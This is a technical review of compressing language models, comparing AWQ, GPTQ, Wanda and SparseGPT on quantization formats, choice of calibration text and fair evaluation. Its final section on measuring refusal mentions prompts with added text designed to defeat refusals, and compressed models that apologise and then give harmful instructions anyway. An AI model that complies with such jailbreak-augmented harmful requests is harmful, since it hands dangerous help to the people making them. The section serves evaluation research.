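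| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 | 3.41 | 3.74 | 5.78 | 6.35 |

AWQ has the lowest perplexity in every column. Its lead over reordered GPTQ is at most 0.05 at 4 bits and between 0.12 and 0.18 at 3 bits. Without reordering, GPTQ does worse than simple rounding on LLaMA 7B.

Later comparisons by other researchers show no consistent winner at 4 bits. In *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), GPTQ gave a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model lower perplexity, while AWQ gave it higher accuracy on four sets of questions, and both versions took up 38 GB. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four benchmarks. With NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, the average score was 77.40 for AWQ, 77.37 for round-to-nearest and 77.33 for GPTQ. With MXFP4, a coarser format, GPTQ scored 76.37, round-to-nearest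 75.44 and AWQ 75.18.

Group size can matter more than the choice between these methods. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) rounded several models to 4 bits and measured a combined score on a range of tasks. Reducing the group size from a whole row to 128 weights raised the score of simple rounding by 0.095 on average. Replacing simple rounding with GPTQ then added 0.020, and replacing it with AWQ added 0.017. These two averages leave out one model whose GPTQ version scored higher than the original. At 8 bits, neither method added more than 0.001.

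Quality often falls sharply below 4 bits, as *D²Quant* (2026) notes, and better rounding becomes more valuable. AWQ and GPTQ can be combined, since AWQ changes the scale of the weights and GPTQ changes how they are rounded. At 2 bits with a group size of 64, simple rounding raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B from 12.47 to about 193,000. GPTQ alone raised it to 28.15, and the combination raised it to 25.70, still about twice the original.

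### Why 4-bit weights make generation faster

Storing weights in 4 bits speeds up generation because the GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every token, and smaller weights take less time to read. Lin and colleagues timed a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. Processing a prompt of 200 tokens took 10 milliseconds, but generating 20 tokens took 310, or 15.5 milliseconds each. The model's weights take up about 14 GB in 16 bits and the GPU reads about 1 TB per second, so reading them takes about 14 of those 15.5 milliseconds. Processing the prompt is much faster per token because the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all 200 tokens.

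The GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle during generation. An RTX 4090 can do 165 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Storing weights in 4 bits raises this from one operation per byte to four, so generation could in theory be four times as fast. The GPU has plenty of spare arithmetic capacity to convert the integers back to 16 bits. Lin and colleagues' software, TinyChat, does the conversion as part of the multiplication, which avoids writing the 16-bit weights back to memory.

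TinyChat ran models on the RTX 4090 2.7 to 3.9 times as fast as Hugging Face's 16-bit software did, though not all of this came from quantization. For Llama 2 7B, other improvements raised the speed from 52 to 62 tokens per second, and 4-bit weights then multiplied that speed by 3.1. Smaller weights also let a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory run Llama 2 13B at 33 tokens per second, although the GPU could not hold even the 7B model in 16 bits.

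Frantar and colleagues saw similar gains with GPTQ. OPT-175B at 3 bits took 130 milliseconds per token on two A6000 GPUs, while the 16-bit version took 589 milliseconds on eight.

The advantage shrinks when a server handles many requests at once, because each weight it reads then serves many tokens and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Marlin is a program for multiplying 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of about 200 works, reports that Marlin stays close to the ideal fourfold speedup for up to 16–32 simultaneous requests. For a complete model in vLLM, the speedup was up to 2.8 times.

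### Software and newer methods in 2026

AWQ is still widely used, but AutoAWQ, the library that popularized it, is no longer actively developed. vLLM's *AutoAWQ* page lists the library as deprecated and directs users to vLLM's own LLM Compressor, which has taken over its functions. The page also points to more than 6,500 ready-made AWQ models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's model-optimization software includes both AWQ and GPTQ, according to Jokar, and Alibaba has released its own AWQ version of Qwen3-32B.

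Several newer methods for rounding weights are alternatives to AWQ. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes AutoRound as using gradients to adjust both how weights are rounded and the limits at which they are clipped. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) lists AQLM, which represents groups of weights by entries from a shared table, and QuIP#, which combines such a table with a rotation.

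A rotation mixes the input channels, so it can spread an outlier over all of them, whereas AWQ and SmoothQuant can only scale each channel up or down. For example, the Hadamard transform, a standard rotation, turns the input [1, 20, 1, 0.5] into [11.25, −9.25, 9.75, −9.75]. Rotation methods also change the weights to match, so the layer's exact output stays the same. QuaRot uses fixed rotations, SpinQuant learns them, and FlatQuant learns a more general transformation.

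These methods are most useful when the activations are also in 4 bits, a setting known as W4A4. Outliers make this much harder than rounding weights alone. Jokar concludes from published comparisons that simple scaling is not enough for W4A4.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

The 4-bit number format that NVIDIA's GPUs can multiply directly has also changed. The A100 can multiply 4-bit integers, but NVIDIA dropped this from the next generation, Hopper. Blackwell GPUs instead multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) and apply the groups' step sizes as part of the multiplication.

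*QATFactory* (2026) describes the two main formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both use one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. MXFP4 gives each group of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and more precise scales, and takes 4.5 bits per value.

Blackwell GPUs gain this extra arithmetic speed only if the activations are also in FP4. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares versions of a family of open models that have the same 4-bit weights but different activation formats. Using 4-bit activations lowered the average on three benchmarks by 0.74 points, but the developers released that version anyway because of its speed. AWQ with 16-bit activations still saves memory on these GPUs, but does not use their FP4 arithmetic.

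### Models released in 4 bits by their developers

Since 2025, some developers have trained their models to work with 4-bit weights, so users do not have to compress them afterwards. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which separate feed-forward parts called experts hold most of the weights.

OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI stored the expert weights in MXFP4 during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These weights make up more than 90 percent of the parameters. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, which would take up 234 GB in 16 bits. The released files take up about 65 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU.

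Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* states that quantization often substantially reduces the performance of reasoning models, which generate very long answers. The company therefore used quantization-aware training on the experts during post-training, with 4-bit integers for the weights, instead of simply rounding a finished model. This roughly doubled generation speed, and the company reported all its benchmark results for the 4-bit version. The model takes up 594 GB, compared with about 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*.

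The largest open models of 2026 follow the same approach. DeepSeek released the chat versions of its V4 models in a mix of FP4 and FP8, and the base versions in FP8. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, again with quantization-aware training.

Jokar found that these mixture-of-experts releases do not use rotations or AWQ's scaling on their 4-bit weights. They rely instead on small groups, training, and higher precision for sensitive parts such as attention. AWQ remains useful for people who have a finished 16-bit model and cannot afford to train it further.

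Models trained this way may have no 16-bit original to compare with. In the Hugging Face discussion *BF16 when?*, a user asks for a 16-bit version of Kimi K3, and another replies that there does not seem to be one. A third quotes the technical report, which states that quantization-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training. Without a 16-bit version trained in the same way, outside researchers cannot directly measure how much the 4-bit weights changed the model's behaviour.

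## Which calibration text is used, and how much does the choice matter?

Before compressing a model, Wanda, AWQ, SparseGPT and GPTQ all run calibration text through it, but they measure different things. The choice of text can affect the result more when a method takes more information from it.

### What each method learns from the text

In a linear layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda records 4,096 norms and AWQ records 4,096 average sizes, one for each input channel.

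SparseGPT and GPTQ need the full matrix H, which has an entry for every pair of channels. For the same layer, H has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 8.4 million of them distinct because H_jk equals H_kj.

A small sample is a poor basis for so many estimates. One passage of 2,048 tokens gives 2,048 lists of activations, which can cover at most half of the layer's 4,096 independent directions. Along the other directions, the method can change the weights without causing any error on the sample. The constant λ that SparseGPT adds to H discourages such changes, but it adds no information about those directions. A sample of 128 passages has enough tokens to cover every direction, although the correlations may still be specific to that kind of text.

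In the example layer, a correction fitted to one input can increase the error on another. After Wanda had pruned the first row to [0.9, −0.1, 0, 0], changing −0.1 to −0.065 restored the exact output of −0.4 for the calibration input [1, 20, 1, 0.5]. For the input [1, 20, −1, −0.5], the original row gives −1.8, the pruned row −1.1 and the corrected row −0.4, so the correction doubles the error from 0.7 to 1.4. The correction works only if the last two inputs are positive when the outlier is positive. Wanda's norms ignore signs, so it would have removed the same weights if calibrated on either input.

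### The usual calibration sets

The papers that introduced Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ all used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, and most later work on pruning does the same. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of web pages filtered to leave clean English text. One filter dropped every page with a curly bracket, which excluded most computer code.

Lin and colleagues calibrated AWQ on a small sample of the Pile, an 800 GB collection of text from 22 sources, including academic papers, code, books and emails. They chose general training text to avoid fitting the model to one task. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) point out in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* that the Pile is no longer available in full because of copyright violations.

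For chat models, people also use instruction data such as Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. These examples resemble a chat model's normal input more closely than web pages do, but most of them are short.

### How much text is enough?

In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) compressed LLaMA-7B using different amounts of calibration text from C4. One of the methods they used was SpQR, a 4-bit method that keeps outlier weights in higher precision. The uncompressed model's perplexity was 5.68.

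| Method | Perplexity, 1 passage | Perplexity, 128 passages |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 2:4 sparsity | 55.26 | 11.12 |
| Wanda, 2:4 sparsity | 12.50 | 11.56 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6.13 | 5.90 |
| SpQR, 4 bits | about 5.74 | about 5.74 |

SparseGPT is better than Wanda with 128 calibration passages but far worse with one, as would be expected because it estimates more values from the passages. Increasing the number of passages from 128 to 512 raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points. GPTQ uses the same kind of matrix as SparseGPT but is much less affected by having few passages, probably because rounding to 4 bits leaves only small errors to correct.

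Wanda and AWQ both need little calibration text. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of LLaMA-7B's weights without a fixed pattern, calibrating on one passage instead of 128 raised perplexity by only 0.4, to 7.66. Lin and colleagues found that AWQ with 16 passages did better than GPTQ with 192 when quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits.

Passage length also matters. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, used Wanda to prune half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B with C4 passages of different lengths. Perplexity was 8.48 with passages of 2,048 tokens, 11.82 with 512 and 29.22 with 128, compared with 6.94 for the original model. If they used the standard 128 passages throughout, even the shortest set contained 16,384 tokens, eight times as many as the single 2,048-token passage that was enough for LLaMA-7B. Shorter passages may give worse results because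 the first token of a passage often has extremely large activations, which distort the norms more when the passage is short.

### Does the source of the text matter?

Lin and colleagues tested AWQ and GPTQ on two very different parts of the Pile, abstracts of medical papers from PubMed and emails from the energy company Enron. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits using calibration text from one source and measured perplexity on both. Compared with calibrating on the same source as the test text, calibrating on the other source raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. This supports their argument that GPTQ fits its calibration sample too closely, at least at 3 bits and with such specialized text.

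Williams and Aletras compared more ordinary sources: C4, Wikipedia, news articles, and two other collections drawn largely from the web, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They took ten separate samples from each source and used them to compress nine models with four methods, which produced 1,800 compressed models. The pruned models had 2:4 sparsity and the quantized ones had 4-bit weights. For each model and method, they calculated the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst of the 50 calibration sets:

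| Method | Gap between best and worst set, by model |
|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 2.4 to 4.8 points |
| Wanda | 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| GPTQ | 0.9 to 1.6 points |
| SpQR | 0.6 to 1.0 points |

Chance explains some of these differences. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA-7B separately with each of ten samples from C4, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 66.4 to 73.0 percent. A difference between two sources could therefore be due to chance if only one sample of each was tested.

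The best source also depends on the test. With SparseGPT, calibrating LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia instead of C4 improved perplexity from 11.06 to 9.96 but lowered average accuracy from 53.9 to 52.0 percent. The perplexity test used Wikipedia articles, so it favoured models calibrated on similar text. Across all nine models, SparseGPT's average accuracy was usually highest with RefinedWeb and lowest with Wikipedia. With Wanda, no source was consistently best.

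### C4, the Pile and task questions

Bandari and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and tested the result on nine sets of questions about arithmetic, logic and common sense. The original model averaged 45.4 percent. With Wanda, the average was 38.2 percent after calibration on the Pile and 36.6 percent after calibration on C4. This difference was larger than the differences between repeated runs. With SparseGPT, the averages were 39.7 and 39.0 percent, too close to tell which calibration source was better.

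At 70 percent sparsity, the Pile's lead with Wanda widened, with a score of 17.1 percent against 12.8 percent. But this is weak evidence that calibrating on the Pile preserved more ability, because nearly all of the gain came from three-choice tests of whether one statement follows from another. Guessing would score about 33 percent on these three tests, and the model calibrated on the Pile scored 32, 12 and 9 percent.

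They also calibrated on questions from the training portions of the nine tests. Using SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, gave an average of 38.7 percent, slightly above the Pile. The gap was larger on the original LLaMA 7B, where SVAMP gave 32.0 percent and the Pile 29.7. A test's own training questions were often not the best calibration text for that test. For example, calibrating on fill-in-the-blank questions gave 59.6 percent on the logic test e-SNLI, compared with 55.4 percent from e-SNLI's own questions.

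The format mattered more than the topic. When each passage contained one question from GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and filler tokens for the rest, the average was only 20.5 percent. Filling the passage with questions and answers raised it to 38.0 percent. Bandari and colleagues credit the worked examples, but much of the improvement may come from replacing the filler with real text. Calibrating on passages of nothing but dots gave 22.4 percent, and random letters and digits gave 27.8 percent.

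### Text written by the model itself

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot sample calibration text from it. Williams and colleagues instead had each model generate its own. They gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, then picked each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The results should resemble the training text, because the model learned its probabilities from that text.

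They tested this on five models, again with 2:4 sparsity for pruning and 4-bit weights for quantization. The table shows average accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-2, which scored 65.8 percent before compression:

| Method | C4 | Wikipedia | Random tokens | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 65.4% | 65.4% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| GPTQ | 64.7% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| SparseGPT | 54.3% | 53.3% | 50.1% | 56.4% |
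| Wanda | 50.4% | 49.9% | 47.0% | 51.5% |

Even calibrating on random tokens lowered the quantized models' scores by less than a point, while the choice of text changed SparseGPT's score by more than six points. With 16 passages generated by the model itself, SparseGPT scored 54.5 percent, slightly more than with 128 passages from C4.

Microsoft trained Phi-2 largely on text generated by another model, which may be why C4 suited it less well. On Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT scored 54.8 percent with C4 and 53.8 percent with the model's own text, while Wanda scored about the same with either. Self-generated text is therefore a reasonable substitute when nothing is known about the training data, but it does not always beat web text.

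### Different skills need different text

Most tests in these studies measure common sense or general language understanding. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* argues that averaging such tests hides most of the effect of the calibration text. It compares calibration sets of 128 passages by their effect on each of four skills, including programming and mathematics. In the table, retention is the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's. The model is Llama 3.1 8B after SparseGPT removed 60 percent of its weights. MetaMath is a collection of maths problems with solutions, and the balanced mix has equal amounts of text for each skill.

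| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Model's own text | 57.2% | 84.0% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| Balanced mix | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

Calibrating on C4 and on the balanced mix gave almost equal results on common sense, but the model calibrated on C4 lost nearly all its programming ability. MetaMath preserved mathematical ability but weakened performance on general language tasks. The balanced mix had the best average of any real text, ahead of all 15 single sources. The researchers chose its texts to match the four groups of tests, which gave it an advantage, but it also led on benchmarks they had not used to design it.

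The model can write the balanced mix itself if the prompts ask for each kind of text separately, such as a school maths problem with its solution. The method then keeps passages whose perplexity is typical of that kind of text, giving priority to those that repeat little of what has already been chosen. Average retention was 57.1 percent, about ten points higher than with text written without prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, retention was 75.8 percent with the prompted text, compared with 74.0 percent with the balanced mix of real text.

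Variety also helped in *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026). Calibration text chosen for its wide vocabulary gave better pruned models than text chosen at random, and did as well as text chosen by a perplexity-based method that took about 240 times as long.

*NIRVANA* (2025), by contrast, reports no consistent relationship between a pruned model's performance and the quality, diversity or amount of its calibration text. Its method tries several small batches and keeps the one for which pruning changes the model's output probabilities least. The findings may differ because this method removes whole neurons and attention heads, so one misjudgement affects many weights at once.

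### Maths and science questions

*Think Before You Prune* (2025) argues that generic text such as C4 is especially unsuitable for calibrating reasoning models, because it does not show which weights matter while a model works through a problem. Von Rad and colleagues tested a related idea on two ordinary chat models. They replaced the usual calibration text with equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K, MATH (a harder maths set) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They either removed half the weights with SparseGPT or quantized the model to 4 bits with AWQ. HellaSwag, in the last column, tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a short text.

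| Model | Method | Calibration text | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | – | 76.8% | 30.2% | 61.4% | 79.1% |
| | SparseGPT | Usual | 36.9% | 8.4% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| | SparseGPT | Questions | 55.0% | 12.0% | 56.9% | 70.9% |
| | AWQ | Usual | 73.3% | 22.0% | 61.2% | 79.2% |
| | AWQ | Questions | 77.9% | 21.6% | 61.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | – | 86.7% | 75.6% | 71.8% | 80.4% |
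| | SparseGPT | Usual | 74.9% | 43.2% | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| | SparseGPT | Questions | 80.1% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| | AWQ | Usual | 86.6% | 72.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| | AWQ | Questions | 84.5% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 54.7% |

Calibrating on the questions recovered almost half of the accuracy Llama had lost to pruning on GSM8K, and about half of what Qwen had lost on MATH-500. Both pruned models still scored well below the originals. This seems to conflict with Bandari and colleagues' finding that calibrating on a task's questions often doesn't help with that task, but their Llama 2 model solved fewer than 6 percent of GSM8K problems even before pruning, so it had little mathematical ability to preserve.

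The quantized models showed no consistent gains. With AWQ, Llama improved on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, while Qwen improved on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K. Qwen's HellaSwag score fell by 25 points, and its ARC-Challenge score fell from 54.4 to 42.5 percent even though the calibration set included ARC-Challenge training questions. These drops are hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' claim that AWQ depends very little on its calibration text. AWQ chooses its exponents and clipping limits by measuring errors on that text, so a narrow sample may result in poor settings, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

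Von Rad and colleagues did not repeat the test with Wanda. Results in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* suggest that the benefit would depend on the model. At 60 percent sparsity, switching the calibration text from C4 to GSM8K raised Llama 3.1 8B's retention of mathematical performance from 14 to 49 percent with SparseGPT, but only from 12 to 18 percent with Wanda. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same switch raised retention with Wanda from 28 to 50 percent.

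### Calibrating for truthfulness

Calibration text could in principle protect other behaviour, such as truthfulness or refusing harmful requests. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this for truthfulness, with calibration text based on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. GPT-4o expanded each question and its correct answers into a longer explanation in the style of C4. The researchers then used Wanda to prune half the weights of three chat models, calibrating on 64 passages of this text and 64 from C4.

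One test trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one classifier's average accuracy fell from 90.1 percent before pruning to 77.8 percent after pruning with C4 alone. With the mixed text it fell to 78.4 percent, and the difference between the two pruned results was well within the variation between runs. Two of the four types of classifier did slightly worse with the mixed text than with C4.

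The other test asked the models to answer the TruthfulQA questions:

| Truthful answers | Original | Wanda, C4 | Wanda, mixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 60.1% | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 67.8% | 60.1% | 61.1% |

The mixed text recovered only about a point in each model, even though Wanda was calibrated on the test questions and their correct answers. Scores for Llama 3.1 on other tasks fell slightly, for example from 65.4 to 64.0 percent on a test of common sense. Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights preserved by the added text have more to do with syntax than with truth. This is plausible, because the score Wanda gives each weight does not measure whether a statement is correct.

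### When the choice matters

The effect of the calibration text grows as pruning removes more weights. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* gives average retention over the four skills for Llama 3.1 8B, pruned with SparseGPT:

| Sparsity | C4 | Balanced mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 4.6 points |
| 40% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 62.1% | 79.3% | 17.2 points |
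| 60% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 18.8 points |

Wanda is less sensitive to the calibration text than SparseGPT, but the difference varies by model. At 60 percent sparsity, replacing C4 with the balanced mix improved Wanda's average by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 13.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. SparseGPT's average improved by 18.8 and 23.9 points, respectively. Unsuitable text still affects Wanda, despite its simpler measurements, because a channel that matters for programming may be almost inactive on web pages.

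For 4-bit quantization, ordinary varied text is usually enough, and switching between general sources rarely moves average accuracy by more than a point or two. Very narrow text is a risk even with AWQ, and GPTQ becomes more sensitive to the choice of text at 3 bits. Anyone pruning half or more of a model's weights should include text for each skill the model needs to keep, then test those skills separately on models pruned with several different calibration samples.

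## How can a compressed model be compared fairly with the original?

Two tests of the same compression method can give different results without either being wrong. The researchers may have compressed their models by different amounts, or used measures that differ in how sensitive they are to the damage compression causes. If a test is small, the difference may also be due to chance.

### Matching the amount of compression

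"50 percent compression" can mean that half the weights are gone or that each weight takes 8 bits instead of 16. These do not save the same amount of space, because a pruned file must also record where the zeros are. A simple way is a mask with one bit for each original weight. If pruning removes a share s of the weights and keeps the rest in 16 bits, the matrix needs

16 · (1 − s) + 1

bits per original weight, or 9 bits at 50 percent sparsity. The 2:4 format also needs 9 bits, since it stores four weights in 36.

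| Compressed matrix | Bits per original weight | Share of 16-bit size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sparsity, one-bit mask | 9 | 56% |
| 2:4 sparsity | 9 | 56% |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 50% |
| 2:4 sparsity, remaining weights in 8 bits | 5 | 31% |
| AWQ, 4 bits, group size 128 | about 4.2 | 26% |

The AWQ figure includes a 16-bit step size and a 4-bit zero point for each group. Pruning would have to remove 80 percent of the weights to reach the same size. At that sparsity, Wanda ruined LLaMA-7B, while 4-bit AWQ barely changed the model's perplexity. Comparing Wanda at 50 percent sparsity with 4-bit AWQ therefore gives Wanda more than twice the storage.

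Papers label compression amounts inconsistently. Xu and colleagues list LLM.int8() as 50 percent compression and AWQ as 75 percent. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give 50 percent for Wanda, magnitude pruning, LLM.int8() and AWQ, which would be wrong for AWQ at its usual 4 bits.

Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, matched the budgets deliberately. They compared 50 percent sparsity with 8-bit storage, 75 percent with 4-bit storage, and so on down to 2 bits. They left out the mask, which favours pruning. Their measure of error was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

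SNR = 10 · log₁₀( E[W²] / E[(W − F(W))²] )

where F(W) is the weight after pruning or rounding. For normally distributed weights, 4-bit rounding gave 19.1 decibels and magnitude pruning to 75 percent gave 5.6. The rounding error is then about 1 percent of the weights' total squared size, and the pruning error is 28 percent. Pruning came out ahead mainly at budgets of 2 or 3 bits, for matrices with extreme outlier weights that make the rounding grid coarse.

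A better algorithm could in principle change this ranking. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore calculated limits on how well any algorithm could do on small pieces of ten layers. Quantization still mostly did better than pruning at moderate compression. It also did better in almost every comparison after they fine-tuned nine models at equal budgets. The one language model among them, OPT-350M, had a perplexity of 14.8 before compression, 15.3 at 4 bits and 35.4 with 75 percent of its weights removed.

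The other eight models process images, and all the pruning was by magnitude, so these experiments do not compare Wanda with AWQ. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares them on two Llama models, with AWQ at 8 bits and Wanda at 50 percent sparsity, which is a fair match in size. The models kept about 99 percent of their performance with AWQ and 87 percent with Wanda.

### What perplexity misses

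In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) assembled a set of tests called LLM-KICK to find damage that perplexity does not reveal. They compressed Vicuna chat models and counted a compressed model as matching the original if it lost no more than 5 percent of the original's score. By their reading, perplexity barely changed until sparsity reached 45 to 60 percent. But on short factual questions, every pruning method caused a loss of more than 5 percent by the time sparsity reached 30 to 35 percent. The pruned models still wrote fluently but got facts wrong.

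As weights were removed, scores fell more abruptly on the factual questions, which required the model to write the answer, than on MMLU, where it only had to choose among four options. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, models with half their weights removed still found it reliably. A benchmark average made up mostly of multiple-choice questions can therefore make a pruned model look better than it would in a chat.

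The case against perplexity is slightly overstated. Jaiswal and colleagues judged the changes in perplexity to be small compared with the enormous changes from magnitude pruning. Wanda at 50 percent sparsity raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by 28 percent, which is not negligible. However, this increase doesn't show which abilities the model has lost.

Perplexity can also hide changes that cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B Chat. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even when the noise cut the share of Wikipedia tokens predicted correctly from 61.3 to 21.5 percent. This exaggerates the problem, because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them would raise the perplexity. But smaller changes in opposite directions do cancel in the average.

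### Reading accuracy and retention

Retention allows averaging across tests of different difficulty, but it is misleading when scores are close to guessing. In *LLMCBench*, Llama 2 7B scored 40.5 percent on MMLU before compression and 23.6 percent after Wanda with 2:4 sparsity. Retention is 58 percent, but guessing would score 25 percent, so the pruned model showed no ability on this test. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, the original scored 50.5 percent and the pruned model 50.6 percent. Retention is 100 percent only because both models scored about what guessing would. Subtracting the guessing score from both results before dividing avoids the problem seen on MMLU, and leaving out tests that the original model cannot do avoids the one seen on QNLI.

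Researchers also need to measure the original model themselves. Yang and colleagues found that one paper reports a perplexity of 12.62 for the uncompressed LLaMA-7B, while another reports 5.68. A difference that large would obscure the effect of most compression methods.

### Answer flips

Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after compression, with these results:

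| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 52 | 8 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 32 |

Both models score 60 percent, but 16 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They don't count a change from one wrong answer to another, so more than 16 answers may differ.

In one of their real cases, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K both in 16 bits and with LLM.int8(), but 12.4 percent of its answers flipped. The test has 1,319 questions, so about 82 answers changed from right to wrong and about the same number from wrong to right.

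This balance is surprising because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-choice test should make it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong, so those answers change more easily. With Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. AWQ changed 3.8 percent of the right answers and 9.5 percent of the wrong ones. The published accuracy and flip rate imply that nearly half of the changed wrong answers became right. Per 1,000 questions, about 24 answers became wrong and 16 became right.

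Flips need questions with correct answers. Researchers can instead compare the two models' probabilities for the next token on any text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

averaged over positions, where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to token v. It ranked the compressed models in Dutta and colleagues' MMLU tests almost exactly as flips did.

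Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that total variation is easier to interpret:

TV = ½ · Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, including ones altered by AWQ, Wanda and magnitude pruning, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. A total variation of 0.08 therefore means that the model's top token changed at roughly 8 percent of positions. KL can't be converted this way because, for small changes, the share grows with the square root of KL multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models with different originals and test texts, the model with the lower KL had more changed top tokens in 11 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent when total variation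 was used. The relationship between total variation and changed top tokens was weaker on computer code for two of the newer models.

### Is a flip a fault?

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement, so any change in behaviour counts against it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object that answers also change between right and wrong without compression. When they ran the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, 1.3 percent of its answers changed in this way. Changing the software or the GPU raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. Computers round the result of every 16-bit operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the answer when two options score almost equally.

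A flip rate also isn't enough to tell whether a model got worse. An FP8 version of the same model flipped 8.7 percent of answers with no loss of accuracy, while a version that used FP8 only inside self-attention flipped 9.0 percent and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. Flips are a good measure of how much a model has changed, which matters most to someone who has already tested the original and wants to rely on those tests. To judge whether the change is harmful, one has to count the flips in each direction.

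### Measuring refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. The easiest way to measure it is to search each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". Chhabra and Khalili did this with 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. They submitted the requests plainly, then with added text designed to defeat refusals, then with altered settings for choosing tokens.

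A list of refusal phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that even a stray space can cause a miss, such as when Yi-1.5-9B wrote "I can not" instead of "I cannot". The list can also count a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), which tests models with whole layers removed, one of the researchers labelled 240 responses without knowing which model had written them. The phrase list agreed with 92 percent of the labels but missed 12 percent of the refusals.

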